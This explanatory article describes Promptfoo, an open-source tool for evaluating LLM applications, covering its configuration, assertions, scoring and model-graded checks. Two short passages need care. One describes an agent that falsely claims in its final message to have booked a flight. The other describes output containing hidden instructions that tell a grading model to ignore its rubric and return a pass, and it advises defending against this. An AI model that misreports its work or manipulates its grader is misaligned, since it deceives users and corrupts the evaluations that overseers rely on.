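# Promptfoo's open-source evaluation framework: configuration, assertions and use

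## What Promptfoo is and how it runs a test file

Promptfoo is an open-source command-line tool and JavaScript library for testing applications built on large language models (LLMs). A developer lists prompts, models and test inputs in a text file. Promptfoo runs every combination, checks the answers against the developer's requirements and shows the results in a table. Each run is called an eval. The same package can also scan an application for security weaknesses.

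Public benchmarks score models on fixed sets of questions, but an application adds its own instructions, documents, software tools and output format, and its users ask about particular things. Dave Guarino, for example, wrote test questions about SNAP, the US food-stamp program. Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*, quotes one of the difficulties: Texas applies asset limits to every applicant, while the vast majority of Californians face none. A model can do well on a general exam and still give a Californian the Texas rule. Guarino therefore tests such details directly, for instance by asking whether someone with a drug felony conviction can get food stamps in Kentucky.

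Promptfoo is meant to replace trial and error, in which a developer types a prompt, reads the reply, changes the wording and tries again. A change that fixes one answer can spoil another that nobody rereads. Promptfoo's *Intro* recommends a repeatable set of test cases that grows as users and testers find new failures.

### Origin and ownership

Ian Webster began the project in 2023. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, dates the repository to 28 April of that year. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company in 2024, and it later added a commercial platform for corporate security teams. By the founders' count, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool when they sold the company.

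On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and planned to build the company's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. The parties did not disclose terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Promptfoo's README, the front page of its code repository, now describes it as part of OpenAI. The code keeps its MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. In June, OpenAI (2026) began recommending Promptfoo to users of its hosted Evals product, which it was winding down.

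OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a conflict of interest, because OpenAI sells models and developers use Promptfoo to decide whether to buy those models or a rival's. *Who owns the trust layer*, a commentary in the newsletter of the software vendor TinyFish, compares this to the position of credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated. In its account, commercial incentives slowly shaped what the agencies examined and what they let pass, without anyone having to act in bad faith. At the time of the sale, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source and to keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models".

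The analogy holds only in part. A rating agency sells its own verdict, whereas a Promptfoo user writes the tests, chooses the models and can read the scoring code. Bias toward OpenAI would be easy to notice in a simple check, such as one for the word "bonjour". It could more easily enter through the choice of default grading model, or through how fast the team repairs a broken connection to a competitor's service. The license doesn't protect against either, since it guarantees access to the code but not its upkeep. So far, Promptfoo has continued to support rivals' models, and the main example in its *Configuration* runs OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. A team that gives its results to a regulator or customer as independent evidence still has more reason to worry about the owner than a team choosing a prompt for itself.

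### The configuration file

By default Promptfoo looks for a file with the name `promptfooconfig.yaml`. YAML is a plain-text format in which indentation shows what belongs to what. This example tests a small translation feature with two prompts, two models and three inputs:

```yaml
description: Translation feature

prompts:
  - 'Translate into {{language}}: {{input}}'
  - 'You are a professional translator. Reply with the {{language}} translation only: {{input}}'

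providers:
  - openai:gpt-6-luna
  - anthropic:messages:claude-sonnet-5

defaultTest:
  assert:
    - type: llm-rubric
      value: gives only a translation, with no comment or explanation

tests:
  - vars:
      language: French
      input: Hello world
    assert:
      - type: icontains
        value: bonjour
  - vars:
      language: Spanish
      input: Where is the library?
    assert:
      - type: icontains
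        value: biblioteca
  - vars:
      language: German
      input: Good morning
    assert:
      - type: icontains
        value: guten morgen
```

The `prompts` are templates, and Promptfoo fills in the parts marked by double braces. The `providers` produce the outputs. Here they are two model APIs (interfaces through which programs use a company's models), but a provider can also be a model on the developer's own computer, an agent or a function. Each entry under `tests` is a test case, with one set of input values under `vars` and the checks that the output must pass under `assert`.

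Promptfoo calls a check an assertion. Every assertion returns a pass or fail verdict, a numeric score and a reason. `icontains` uses code to look for a piece of text, ignoring case. `llm-rubric` uses a second model, the grader, to judge the output against a written criterion. Because the rubric is under `defaultTest`, it applies to all three test cases in addition to their own checks. A test case can opt out with `disableDefaultAsserts` and still inherit the other shared settings, such as default variables.

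The word "provider" can easily confuse newcomers because its effect depends on where it appears. The top-level `providers` list names the models under test. A `provider` inside `defaultTest.options` selects the grader. A `provider` set directly on a test case replaces the models under test for that case only.

Promptfoo can read test cases from separate files, spreadsheets and Google Sheets as well as from this file, which suits colleagues who know the subject but do not program. A script can also supply a variable, so a test can fetch the passage that a document search actually returns instead of using one pasted in months ago. Assertions are optional. Without them, the run still produces the table, and a person can judge the answers.

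### Counting the calls

The file above produces 12 outputs (2 prompts × 2 providers × 3 test cases). Each cell in the results table shows one output and its verdict. The `repeat` setting, which defaults to 1, multiplies the number of outputs, so setting it to 3 produces 36.

With one model-graded assertion per output, a single run needs 12 grading calls in addition to its 12 provider calls, and three repeats need 72 calls in total, unless the cache supplies some of the responses. One sample in Promptfoo's *Getting started* sends 15 riddles to three OpenAI models, which takes 45 calls. Four of the riddles have a rubric, which adds 12 grading calls.

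A short test file can produce many outputs because Promptfoo runs every combination of the values a test case lists for its variables. If one test case lists three languages and three inputs, Promptfoo runs all nine pairs, which produces 36 outputs with two prompts and two providers. Users can reduce the number by limiting a test case to certain prompts, as Promptfoo's *Test cases* explains, or by using the filters in Promptfoo's *Command line* to run only the first few cases, a random sample or the cases that failed last time.

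These calculations count calls to providers, so an agent that calls a model six times before it answers counts as one call, even though all six model calls are billed.

### One result cell from start to finish

To produce the cell for the French test case, the second prompt and Claude Sonnet 5, the command `promptfoo eval` first loads the configuration file and the files it refers to, fills in any environment variables (settings held outside the file, such as a folder path) and applies the shared settings from `defaultTest`. Some mistakes surface at this point. For example, a test case that refers to a nonexistent prompt stops the run before it has cost any money.

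Promptfoo then fills the template using Nunjucks, a JavaScript templating language that also allows loops and conditions. If the developer has supplied a `transformVars` function, it adjusts the input values first, perhaps to trim stray spaces. The finished prompt is "You are a professional translator. Reply with the French translation only: Hello world".

Promptfoo sends that text to Anthropic's API. Besides the answer, the response record can include an error message, the number of tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill), the cost, and flags for an explicit refusal and a cached response.

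A developer can clean up the output before any check runs, for example by cutting a structured reply down to one field. Promptfoo calls this step a transform. It runs the provider's transform first, then the test's. A test case's own transform replaces the one in `defaultTest`, so a developer who writes a special transform for one case loses the shared clean-up there. Assertions check only the transformed output, so if a transform converts everything to capitals, a later check on capitalization can't test how the original was capitalized.

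Promptfoo then runs the assertions, up to three at a time by default. Suppose Claude answered "Bonjour le monde". Promptfoo's code finds "bonjour" immediately, but it has to call the grader to apply the rubric. Promptfoo combines the two verdicts into one result and one score for the cell, and saves these with the prompt, variables, response, response time and the reasons for each verdict.

### Running many cells, and running other code

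The remaining eleven cells go through the same steps, several at once. Promptfoo allows four concurrent requests by default, and the `delay` setting adds a pause after each call, which helps with providers that limit the rate of requests. For tests that have to wait for others, `storeOutputAs` saves one test's output as a variable for later tests, and `runSerially` takes a test case out of the parallel queue.

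Developers can also use what Promptfoo calls extension hooks to run their own Python or JavaScript before the whole run, before each test, after each test and after the whole run. Hooks might fill a test database at the start and empty it at the end. The two "before" hooks can also change the eval itself if they return the altered data. A sample hook in Promptfoo's *Reference* adds a Spanish test case that isn't in the configuration file, then puts "Pirate" in front of every language. Anyone reproducing an eval with hooks needs the hook code as well as the YAML.

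Custom providers matter more for most teams because they let developers test the application itself. A custom provider is a function that receives the finished prompt and returns an output. Inside it, the developer can call the same code that serves customers, including its document search, tools and filters. Testing `openai:gpt-6-luna` with a copied prompt tests only the model with that prompt, not the rest of the application.

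The Node library (Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser) offers the same engine to other programs. Its main function, `evaluate()`, takes prompts, providers and tests as a JavaScript object. Here the provider is a shop's own customer-service function:

```js
import { evaluate } from 'promptfoo';
import { answerCustomer } from './app.js';

const record = await evaluate({
  prompts: ['{{question}}'],
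  providers: async (prompt) => ({ output: await answerCustomer(prompt) }),
  tests: [
    {
      vars: { question: 'Can I return opened goods?' },
      assert: [{ type: 'icontains', value: '30 days' }],
    },
  ],
});

const summary = await record.toEvaluateSummary();
console.log(summary.stats.successes, summary.stats.failures);
```

The function returns a record of the eval, and `toEvaluateSummary()` turns that record into plain data. According to Promptfoo's *Node Module API Reference*, the library can also load a provider by itself or run one assertion on an existing output. This helps a developer who suspects that the fault is in the check rather than the model.

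### Reading the results

At the end of a run, Promptfoo prints a table in the terminal, followed by totals. It also saves the eval in `~/.promptfoo`, a folder in the user's home directory, unless the user adds `--no-write`. Willison found a SQLite database there, a single file that other software can open and query. The command `promptfoo view` starts a local web server and shows the saved evals in a browser.

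Willison's run of the food-stamp questions shows how errors can make a pass rate misleading. Promptfoo reported 78 successes, 47 failures and 50 errors, with a pass rate of 44.57 percent. The errors occurred because Willison had stored the key for Google's models under the wrong name, so those calls produced no answers. Promptfoo still counted them, dividing the successes by all 175 cells. Among the 125 cells with answers, the pass rate was 62.4 percent. Willison could see the cause because the summary lists errors separately, but someone who saw only the percentage would have thought the models were much worse than they were.

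Other problems show up only when a person compares the cells side by side. Two models may each pass two of the three translations but fail on different languages, which matters to a company with many German customers. A check that searches for "bonjour" may be too strict, because it rejects "Salut tout le monde", a defensible French greeting to the world. It may also be too loose, because it accepts a rambling reply that mentions "bonjour" anywhere. The test set can also mislead, as in the sample file of 15 riddles, which includes the one about breath twice in slightly different words. A model that misses it may well lose two points for the same gap.

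Promptfoo's *Using the web viewer* describes a filter for differing outputs, a comparison with an earlier eval and a chart that plots two prompts' scores against each other. A reviewer can also override the automatic verdict by marking a cell as passed or failed, and can leave a comment. Exports include these ratings, so a spreadsheet of results may mix human verdicts with automatic ones.

### What leaves the user's machine

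Promptfoo runs on the user's computer, and its *Frequently asked questions* confirms that by default no Promptfoo server stands between the user and the model. But each call to a remote model sends the finished prompt, including test data, to the company that runs the model. In the translation example, OpenAI and Anthropic both receive the text. Promptfoo's README says that evals run "100% locally" and that "your prompts never leave your machine", but the second statement is false for anyone who tests a remote model. Promptfoo's *Intro* says more carefully that evals run on the user's machine "and call the configured providers".

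Model-graded assertions also send the output being tested to the grading model, so if an OpenAI model grades Claude's translations, OpenAI receives them. A team with confidential data has to choose the grader as carefully as the models it tests. Prompts and outputs stay on the team's own infrastructure only if the grader and all the tested models run there.

Promptfoo also collects usage data by default. According to Promptfoo's *Telemetry*, this covers the commands a user runs, the types of assertion, the package version and, if the user has an account on the machine, the account's ID and email address. It excludes prompts, outputs and test cases. Setting `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` turns the collection off, though Promptfoo records the opt-out and may attach the user's email to that record. A separate setting stops the check for new versions.

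When a user creates a link to an eval, Promptfoo uploads a snapshot that can contain the prompts, variables, outputs and provider settings, according to Promptfoo's *Sharing*. Links on Promptfoo's cloud service are private to the user's organization. A team can upload to its own server instead, or disable sharing with `sharing: false` in the configuration file. Promptfoo does not automatically upload API keys stored in environment variables, but it may upload a key that someone has pasted into the configuration file.

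Promptfoo's optional hosted features matter mainly for security scans. If a user has neither an OpenAI key nor a ChatGPT login for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a scan relies on Promptfoo's servers to write the attacks and grade the application's responses. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, to grade a response, the servers receive the prompt, the response and the grading criteria.

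For offline work, the developers list five environment variables that turn off the common hosted features, but they warn that these settings do not act as a firewall. A strict setup also needs local models and a block on outgoing network traffic, partly because the user's own custom assertions, providers and hooks can send data anywhere. This code runs with the user's full permissions and, according to Promptfoo's *Security Policy*, without a sandbox, so a configuration file from an unknown source warrants as much caution as an unknown program.

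## Checks that code computes, and how their scores combine

The search for "bonjour" in the translation example is a deterministic assertion. Code computes the verdict, so the same output always gets the same verdict. But code can test only what it can measure, such as whether a word appears, and that may not determine whether an answer is right.

### The parts of an assertion

Every assertion needs a `type`, which selects the check. Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics* lists the optional fields, including these:

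| Field | What it does |
|---|---|
| `value` | Gives the text, number, schema or code to check against |
| `threshold` | Sets the score needed to pass, or the maximum for measures such as cost |
| `weight` | Sets how much the check counts in the test's score (1 by default) |
| `metric` | Labels the result so that Promptfoo can report related checks together |
| `transform` | Changes the output for this check only |

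This check fails if the first line of an answer promises a guaranteed refund, and it counts double:

```yaml
- type: not-icontains
  value: guaranteed refund
  transform: output.split('\n')[0]
  weight: 2
  metric: policy
```

The prefix `not-` reverses the result of any assertion type. Negated checks can easily pass by accident. For example, "Sorry, I can't help" passes a check for the absence of a forbidden promise, so the test needs a second check for what the answer should contain. A negated check can also test something other than what the developer intended. `not-is-valid-function-call` passes when a model calls a function with invalid arguments, so it doesn't test whether the model refrained from calling one.

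### What the built-in checks inspect

The simplest types check text. `equals` requires an exact match, `starts-with` checks the opening, and `regex` checks for a pattern such as four digits in a row. `contains-all` and `contains-any` take lists of phrases. `word-count` limits length, and `levenshtein` allows up to a set number of single-character edits, so "colour" can match "color".

Like the "bonjour" check, any substring search can be too loose or too strict. A search for "Canberra" accepts the false statement "Australia's capital is Sydney, not Canberra", while a search for "1,000" rejects a correct answer written as "1000". Accented letters cause a similar problem that is harder to see, because a computer can store "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent. The two look identical on screen, but `equals` treats them as different unless the developer sets `normalizeUnicode: true`.

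Other types check structure. `is-json` requires the whole output to be valid JSON, a common format for data that programs exchange, while `contains-json` allows text around it. Both accept a schema that lists the required fields and permitted values, for example a latitude between −90 and 90. The coordinates of Paris would satisfy that schema even if the user had asked about Rome. `is-sql` parses a database query and can restrict which tables and columns the query uses, and `is-xml` can require particular elements. These checks matter most when another program reads the output, since a missing bracket can break that program even if the content is good.

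A third group compares the output with a reference text. The three ROUGE types count shared words (`rouge-n`), words in the same order (`rouge-l`) or ordered pairs of words (`rouge-s`). They report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the output that matches the reference, with recall, the share of the reference that the output covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

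Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* gives these scores for comparisons with "the quick brown fox":

| Output | `rouge-n` | `rouge-l` | `rouge-s` |
|---|---|---|---|
| the very quick brown fox | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| brown fox quick the | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The scrambled sentence gets full marks on `rouge-n`. Dropping a single word can do more harm than scrambling, and the output can still pass. If the reference is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" and the output omits "not", it scores 0.92 on `rouge-n` and `rouge-l` and 0.83 on `rouge-s`, all above the default threshold of 0.75. It also scores about 0.67 on the standard formula for BLEU, a measure from machine translation, for which Promptfoo's default threshold is 0.5. Promptfoo recommends BLEU for verifying that a model isn't inventing information, but counting matching phrases isn't enough to verify that. Promptfoo is more careful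 about METEOR, a related measure that also accepts synonyms, and says it doesn't measure factual accuracy.

`cost` compares the price the provider reports with a maximum in dollars, and `latency` compares the response time with a maximum in milliseconds. Because both check the call rather than the answer, the same text can pass once and fail the next time. Latency checks work only with the cache off. `finish-reason` checks why the model stopped, which helps find answers that hit a length limit.

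### Tool calls and the steps of an agent

An agent may say in its final message that it has booked a flight when it hasn't, so several assertion types check the agent's calls to software tools. For example, `is-valid-openai-tools-call` tests whether the calls fit the tools' schemas.

`tool-call-f1` tests whether the agent chose the right tools. Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York and a flight to Los Angeles. The developer expects calls to `get_weather` and `book_flight`, but the agent calls only `get_weather`:

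- Precision is 1/1 = 1, because the one tool it called was correct.
- Recall is 1/2 = 0.5, because it called one of the two expected tools.
- F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667.

The default threshold is 1, so this agent fails. An agent that calls both tools and an unnecessary `search` has a precision of 0.667, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would pass the second agent and fail the first. Passing the second agent may be reasonable if the extra call is a search, but its score would be the same if that call deleted the customer's account.

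The check compares only the names of the tools. It ignores their arguments, their order and the number of calls, so an agent that books a flight to Lisbon instead of Los Angeles gets full marks. Promptfoo's trajectory assertions cover these gaps:

- `trajectory:tool-used` checks that the agent used a tool, and can limit how many times.
- `trajectory:tool-args-match` checks the arguments. By default it ignores extra ones. Its `exact` mode rejects them, which would expose an unexpected `delete_database: true`.
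- `trajectory:tool-sequence` checks the order. By default it allows other steps in between.
- `trajectory:step-count` limits the number of steps, for example to three shell commands.

All four need a trace, a record of the agent's steps. Promptfoo collects traces through OpenTelemetry, a common standard, but the developer must turn tracing on and use a provider that records its tool calls. Related types count the recorded operations (`trace-span-count`), time them (`trace-span-duration`) or check for errors (`trace-error-spans`). In the timing check, the 95th percentile must be written as `percentile: 95`. Writing `0.95` is a mistake that is easy to miss, and it makes the check test roughly the fastest operation instead of one of the slowest.

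Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) date the three `trace-` checks to July 2025 and `tool-call-f1` to December 2025, so older installations may lack them.

### Custom code

When no built-in type fits, developers can write their own check. This one multiplies a price by a quantity and looks for the total in the answer:

```yaml
- type: javascript
  value: |
    const total = context.vars.price * context.vars.quantity;
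    return output.includes(total.toFixed(2));
```

For three items at 4.50 it looks for "13.50". It would also accept "113.50", because it is still a substring check.

According to Promptfoo's *Javascript assertions*, a JavaScript check can return true or false, a number that serves as the score, or an object with a verdict, score and reason. It can also read the test's variables, the provider's full response and any trace. Python checks work the same way. If the Python code is in a separate file, Promptfoo looks for a function named `get_assert` by default, according to its *Python assertions*. A `webhook` check sends the output and the test's variables to a web address, which must reply with `pass: true` or `pass: false`. This suits teams that already run a validation service. Any custom check that relies on an outside service is deterministic only if that service is deterministic.

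Bugs in custom checks can cause both false failures and false passes. If the code throws an error, the assertion fails, and the totals include a failure that has nothing to do with the model. The sample trace checks for both languages return true when there is no trace, so a developer who copies one and forgets to turn on tracing will see it pass every time. `trace-span-count` is safer because it raises an error when there is no trace.

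### From several verdicts to one score

A test case with several assertions gets one score, the weighted average:

test score = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

In Promptfoo's example, an `equals` check for "Hello world" has weight 2 and a `contains` check for "world" has weight 1. The output "Goodbye world" fails the first and passes the second, so it scores (2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.33.

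Whether the test passes depends on a separate setting, the test case's threshold. Without one, every assertion with a nonzero weight must pass, so "Goodbye world" fails. If one is set, only the average counts, so "Goodbye world" fails at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.2, despite failing the `equals` check.

Promptfoo does not rescale scores before averaging them, so custom scores should stay between 0 and 1. One sample custom check returns ten times the logarithm of the output's length, which is about 46 for a 100-character answer. If four other checks scored 0, the test's average would still be above 9, which exceeds any ordinary threshold.

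Negating a check does not always reverse its score. If a script returns 0.1 against a threshold of 0.5, `not-javascript` turns the failure into a pass but leaves the score at 0.1, which lowers the average. `not-webhook` reverses both the result and the score.

### When the average hides a serious failure

Suppose a shop tests its customer-service assistant with five equally weighted checks and a test threshold of 0.8. Four cover the return period given in the answer and the answer's length, tone and completeness. The fifth checks that the answer does not reveal another customer's email address. If only the privacy check fails, the score is 4/5 = 0.8 and the test passes.

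Giving the privacy check a weight of 2 solves the problem at first, because its failure now lowers the score to 4/6 = 0.67. But if a colleague later adds five more checks of weight 1, the same failure gives a score of 9/11 = 0.82, and the test passes again.

A sturdier solution is to remove the test's threshold and put the less important checks in an `assert-set`, a group with a threshold of its own:

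```yaml
assert:
  - type: not-icontains
    value: jane@example.com
  - type: assert-set
    threshold: 0.75
    assert:
      - type: icontains
        value: 30 days
      - type: word-count
        value:
          max: 120
      - type: not-icontains
        value: as an AI
      - type: finish-reason
        value: stop
```

The email check must now pass, and so must the set, which tolerates one failure among its four members.

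For more complicated rules, developers can replace the average with a scoring function. It receives the scores by `metric` name, so each assertion needs a label. Here the email check has the label `privacy` and the other four share the label `quality`:

```js
module.exports = (scores) => {
  const pass = scores.privacy === 1 && scores.quality >= 0.75;
  return {
    pass,
    score: pass ? scores.quality : 0,
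    reason: pass ? 'Requirements met' : 'Privacy breach or low quality',
  };
};
```

The setting `assertScoringFunction: file://scoring.js` applies the function to one test case, or to all of them if it is under `defaultTest`.

### Measurements that don't decide the verdict

An assertion with `weight: 0` always passes and is left out of the average score, but Promptfoo still reports its value if it has a metric name. This is useful for recording numbers that shouldn't fail a test, such as cost. Setting a privacy check's weight to zero would disable the protection, because the check could never fail. An `assert-set` with zero weight is also left out of the average, but it can still fail the test.

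Metric names also let Promptfoo combine results across test cases. A developer might label every style check `Tone` and see one figure for each prompt and model. Derived metrics apply a formula to these totals after the run. If a model estimates prices, for example, a custom check can return each estimate's percentage error under the name `APE`. The formula `APE / __count` then divides the total by the number of test cases, so errors of 10 and 30 percent give a mean of 20 percent. Misspelled names can go unnoticed because Promptfoo reports a missing input only in its debugging log.

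### Choosing which checks to write

Requiring every check to pass avoids the privacy problem, but one faulty check can then reject a good answer. In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly such false failures add up. Their system writes checks from a prompt's editing history, because an added instruction such as "keep the note under 100 words" usually points to an earlier failure. They classified the edits in 19 LLM applications and had GPT-4 turn such edits into Python checks, some of which called a model. They tested the system on nine applications, with about 75 labeled outputs for each.

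Together, the generated checks rejected every good output. The researchers then removed each check that alone rejected more than a quarter of the good outputs. In a fashion application, 67 checks remained, and together they still rejected 88 percent of the good outputs. Low error rates are enough to cause this. If 67 independent checks each wrongly reject 3 percent of good outputs, together they reject 87 percent.

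SPADE instead selects checks as a group, dropping redundant ones and limiting the false failures of the whole group. Across the nine applications, it kept 168 checks instead of 235, and the average false failure rate fell from 32 to 10 percent. The paper's headline reductions of 14 and 21 percent are differences in percentage points. However, the selected checks missed some bad outputs. In the fashion application, the share of bad outputs caught fell from 97 to 62 percent. Because Shankar and colleagues selected and scored the checks on the same outputs, results on new outputs may be worse.

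GPT-4 also wrote some checks that didn't test whether the answer followed the instruction. For example, its check for "avoid unrelated ideas" searched the answer for phrases such as "unrelated". Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but false failures will still accumulate as a team adds imperfect checks.

Promptfoo users can measure the problem on their own checks. They need a file of saved outputs that a person has judged to be good, and this command runs the assertions on them without calling the tested model again:

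```
promptfoo eval --assertions asserts.yaml --model-outputs outputs.json
```

Every failure is then a false one. A second file of bad outputs shows what the checks miss.

In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) studied how to decide what to check, the step before writing code. They collected 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly and used GPT-4o to write, complete and prune a list of criteria for each prompt, producing 12,623 criteria in total. People reviewed a sample. For a prompt that asks for at most five highlights from a financial table, the researchers consider "no more than five highlights" a good criterion. They reject "specific and not overly broad" because it is too vague to measure, and correct spelling because it is not specific to the task.

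Vir and colleagues also trained two small open models on part of the collection and compared the criteria these models wrote for other prompts with the reference lists. The small models scored 0.82 for similarity of meaning, against 0.68 for GPT-4o working in a single step. This shows that a small model can learn to imitate the three-step process, but not that the criteria catch more bad answers, because GPT-4o wrote the reference lists and they did not test the criteria on real outputs.

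Even a well-chosen check finds no failures if the test inputs are too easy. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to extract rules from a prompt and then write inputs likely to break them. On 22 prompts and four models, these inputs led to more rule violations, as judged by a model, than those from a simpler generator. One prompt asked for a word's part-of-speech tag and nothing else, yet GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" in front of the tag. An `equals` check would catch that, but the developer would have to supply the correct tag, because PromptPex generates only the inputs.

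## Checks that another language model grades

Code can check that a translation contains "bonjour", but not that it keeps the meaning of the original. A grading model can judge meaning and accept a correct answer in any wording, but it makes mistakes, so developers have to test the grader too.

### How `llm-rubric` reaches a verdict

The rubric in the translation example, "gives only a translation, with no comment or explanation", requires the grader to see only the output. A rubric about meaning also requires the original text, which the developer can insert with test variables:

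```yaml
- type: llm-rubric
  value: 'Translates "{{input}}" into {{language}} without changing its meaning'
```

For the French test case, Promptfoo changes this to "Translates "Hello world" into French without changing its meaning". It puts the rubric and the output into a grading prompt and sends that to the grader, which replies in JSON:

```json
{
  "reason": "The French text means the same as the original.",
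  "score": 1,
  "pass": true
}
```

The grader's score and its `pass` verdict can disagree. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, when no threshold is set, an explicit `pass` value decides the result, and if the grader omits `pass`, any score above zero passes. When a threshold is set, the score must reach it, and an explicit `pass: false` still fails the output.

| Grader's reply | No threshold | Threshold of 0.8 |
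|---|---|---|
| `pass: true`, `score: 0` | Pass | Fail |
| `pass: false`, `score: 0.9` | Fail | Fail |
| `score: 0.3` only | Pass | Fail |
| `score: 0.9` only | Pass | Pass |
| Neither field | Fail (grader error) | Fail (grader error) |

If a rubric allows partial credit and has the grader return only a score, almost any output will pass unless the rubric has a threshold. A score of 0 lowers the test case's weighted average even when the result is `pass: true`.

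When the grader's service is down or its reply is unreadable, Promptfoo fails both `llm-rubric` and its negated form, `not-llm-rubric`, because a failed call is no evidence either way. Suppose a shop uses `not-llm-rubric` with the criterion "reveals another customer's address". If Promptfoo reversed every failure, an outage at the grader's company would make every answer pass, including those that leak an address.

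The output can also contain instructions that manipulate the grader, such as a hidden comment telling it to ignore the rubric and return `pass: true`. Developers can replace the grading prompt through the `rubricPrompt` setting. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* recommends a prompt that labels the output as untrusted, and a separate check for instructions aimed at the grader. It warns that putting tags around the output does not create a security boundary.

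### Which model does the grading

If the developer doesn't name a grader, Promptfoo chooses one based on the credentials on the machine. It uses an OpenAI model if there is an OpenAI key, Claude Sonnet 5 if there is only an Anthropic key, and Gemini 2.5 Pro if there is only a Google AI Studio key. Two colleagues can therefore run the same file and get verdicts from different models. Promptfoo's documentation is inconsistent about the default OpenAI model. *LLM Rubric* lists GPT-5, while *Model-graded metrics* lists GPT-6 Sol.

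Naming the grader in the configuration file removes the doubt. For `llm-rubric` and similar checks of the output, Promptfoo uses the first of these that it finds:

1. `provider` on the assertion
2. `options.provider` on the test case
3. `defaultTest.options.provider`
4. `defaultTest.provider`
5. the default for the available credentials

The command-line option `--grader` also overrides the default, but it is unclear from the documentation whether this option or a grader set on an assertion takes precedence, so it is safer not to combine them.

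The fourth setting can cause trouble because its main purpose is to choose the model under test. If a developer sets it and names no grader, the model under test grades its own output. Teams that run a grader on their own server can also lose the grader's address by mistake. If they set the address in `defaultTest.options.provider` and then repeat only the model's name on an assertion, the assertion's setting replaces the whole entry.

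### Other checks that use a model

Promptfoo's other model-assisted checks differ mainly in what they compare:

| Type | What it compares | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| `model-graded-closedqa` | Output and one criterion | The grader answers Y or N |
| `factuality` | Output and a reference answer | Fails if the two disagree |
| `g-eval` | Output and one or more criteria | The grader writes evaluation steps, then scores the output in a second call |
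| `similar` | Output and a reference text | Measures closeness in meaning |
| `answer-relevance` | Output and the user's question | Scores how directly the output relates to the question |
| `context-recall` | Retrieved text and an expected fact | Scores whether the text contains the fact |
| `context-relevance` | Retrieved text and the question | Share of the text needed for an answer |
| `context-faithfulness` | Output and retrieved text | Share of the output's claims that the text supports |
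| `select-best` | All outputs for one test case | The best one passes and the others fail |
| `agent-rubric` | Output, files and a rubric | Same rules as `llm-rubric` |
| `trajectory:goal-success` | An agent's recorded steps, its final output and a goal | The grader decides whether the agent achieved the goal |

According to Promptfoo's *Factuality*, the `factuality` check passes an answer that contains more than the reference as long as the two are consistent. If the reference is "Sacramento is the capital of California", an answer that adds an invented founding date can therefore pass. Setting `superset: 0` rejects all answers with such additions, including true ones.

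When `g-eval` has several criteria, it averages their scores, and the average can hide a serious failure, just as a test case's average can. One example in Promptfoo's *G-Eval* combines professional tone, correct terminology and a ban on revealing confidential information. An answer that scored 1 on the first two and 0.2 on the ban would average 0.73, above the default threshold of 0.7, so it could pass despite revealing confidential information. The ban is better written as a separate assertion.

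`similar` compares two texts using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, rather than a grader's verdict. Texts about the same subject get similar numbers even if one is wrong. In a demonstration from LlamaIndex, a software library for connecting models to data, "The sky is yellow" scored 0.918 against "The sky is blue" and passed. Promptfoo's default embedding model may give a different score, but developers should try some wrong answers before choosing a threshold.

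The three `context-` checks help locate faults in applications that search documents before answering. If `context-recall` fails, the search probably missed the necessary fact. If it passes but `context-faithfulness` fails, the model probably added something the documents don't support. In an example from Promptfoo's *Context faithfulness*, the source contains only the fact that Paris is the capital of France. An answer that adds the city's population scores 0.5, even if the figure is right. The documentation gives both 0 and 0.5 as the default threshold for this check. Every answer would pass at 0, so developers should set their own threshold.

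Promptfoo's *Context relevance* explains that the `context-relevance` check counts only the minimum text needed for an answer, so useful background lowers the score. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the search went badly.

The `select-best` pass rate doesn't measure absolute quality. The translation example has four outputs per test case, so exactly one in four passes this check, regardless of their quality. `max-score` also picks one winner, but it uses the scores from the other assertions and makes no grading call. It can require a minimum score.

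`agent-rubric` uses a coding agent as the grader, so the grader can inspect files instead of relying on what the tested agent reports. According to Promptfoo's *Agent Rubric*, the grader runs by default in a temporary folder without the developer's project, so the developer has to give it the right folder, preferably with read-only access.

### How well graders agree with people

When the criteria are clear, a grader can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable model behavior, six people checked 90 responses for specific rubric violations, two people per response. Their labels matched the grader's 86.7 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between pairs of people.

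A grader can agree with people on most answers and still give the wrong pass rate. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the grader and human raters agreed on 88.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers, but the grader passed 62.1 percent and the raters passed 72 percent. The grader rejected an answer that the raters accepted in 10.8 percent of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9 percent. One cause may be that the grader marked down answers that were accurate but not specific enough.

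Graders can also do worse on text written by models, which is what Promptfoo users usually test. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini met the researchers' standard for replacing a human reviewer on human-written solutions, but not on model-written ones. Its marks for the correctness of the result had a correlation with human marks of 0.76 on human solutions and 0.62 on model solutions. The study had too few reviewers to be conclusive, but its results are a reason to calibrate a grader on the application's own outputs.

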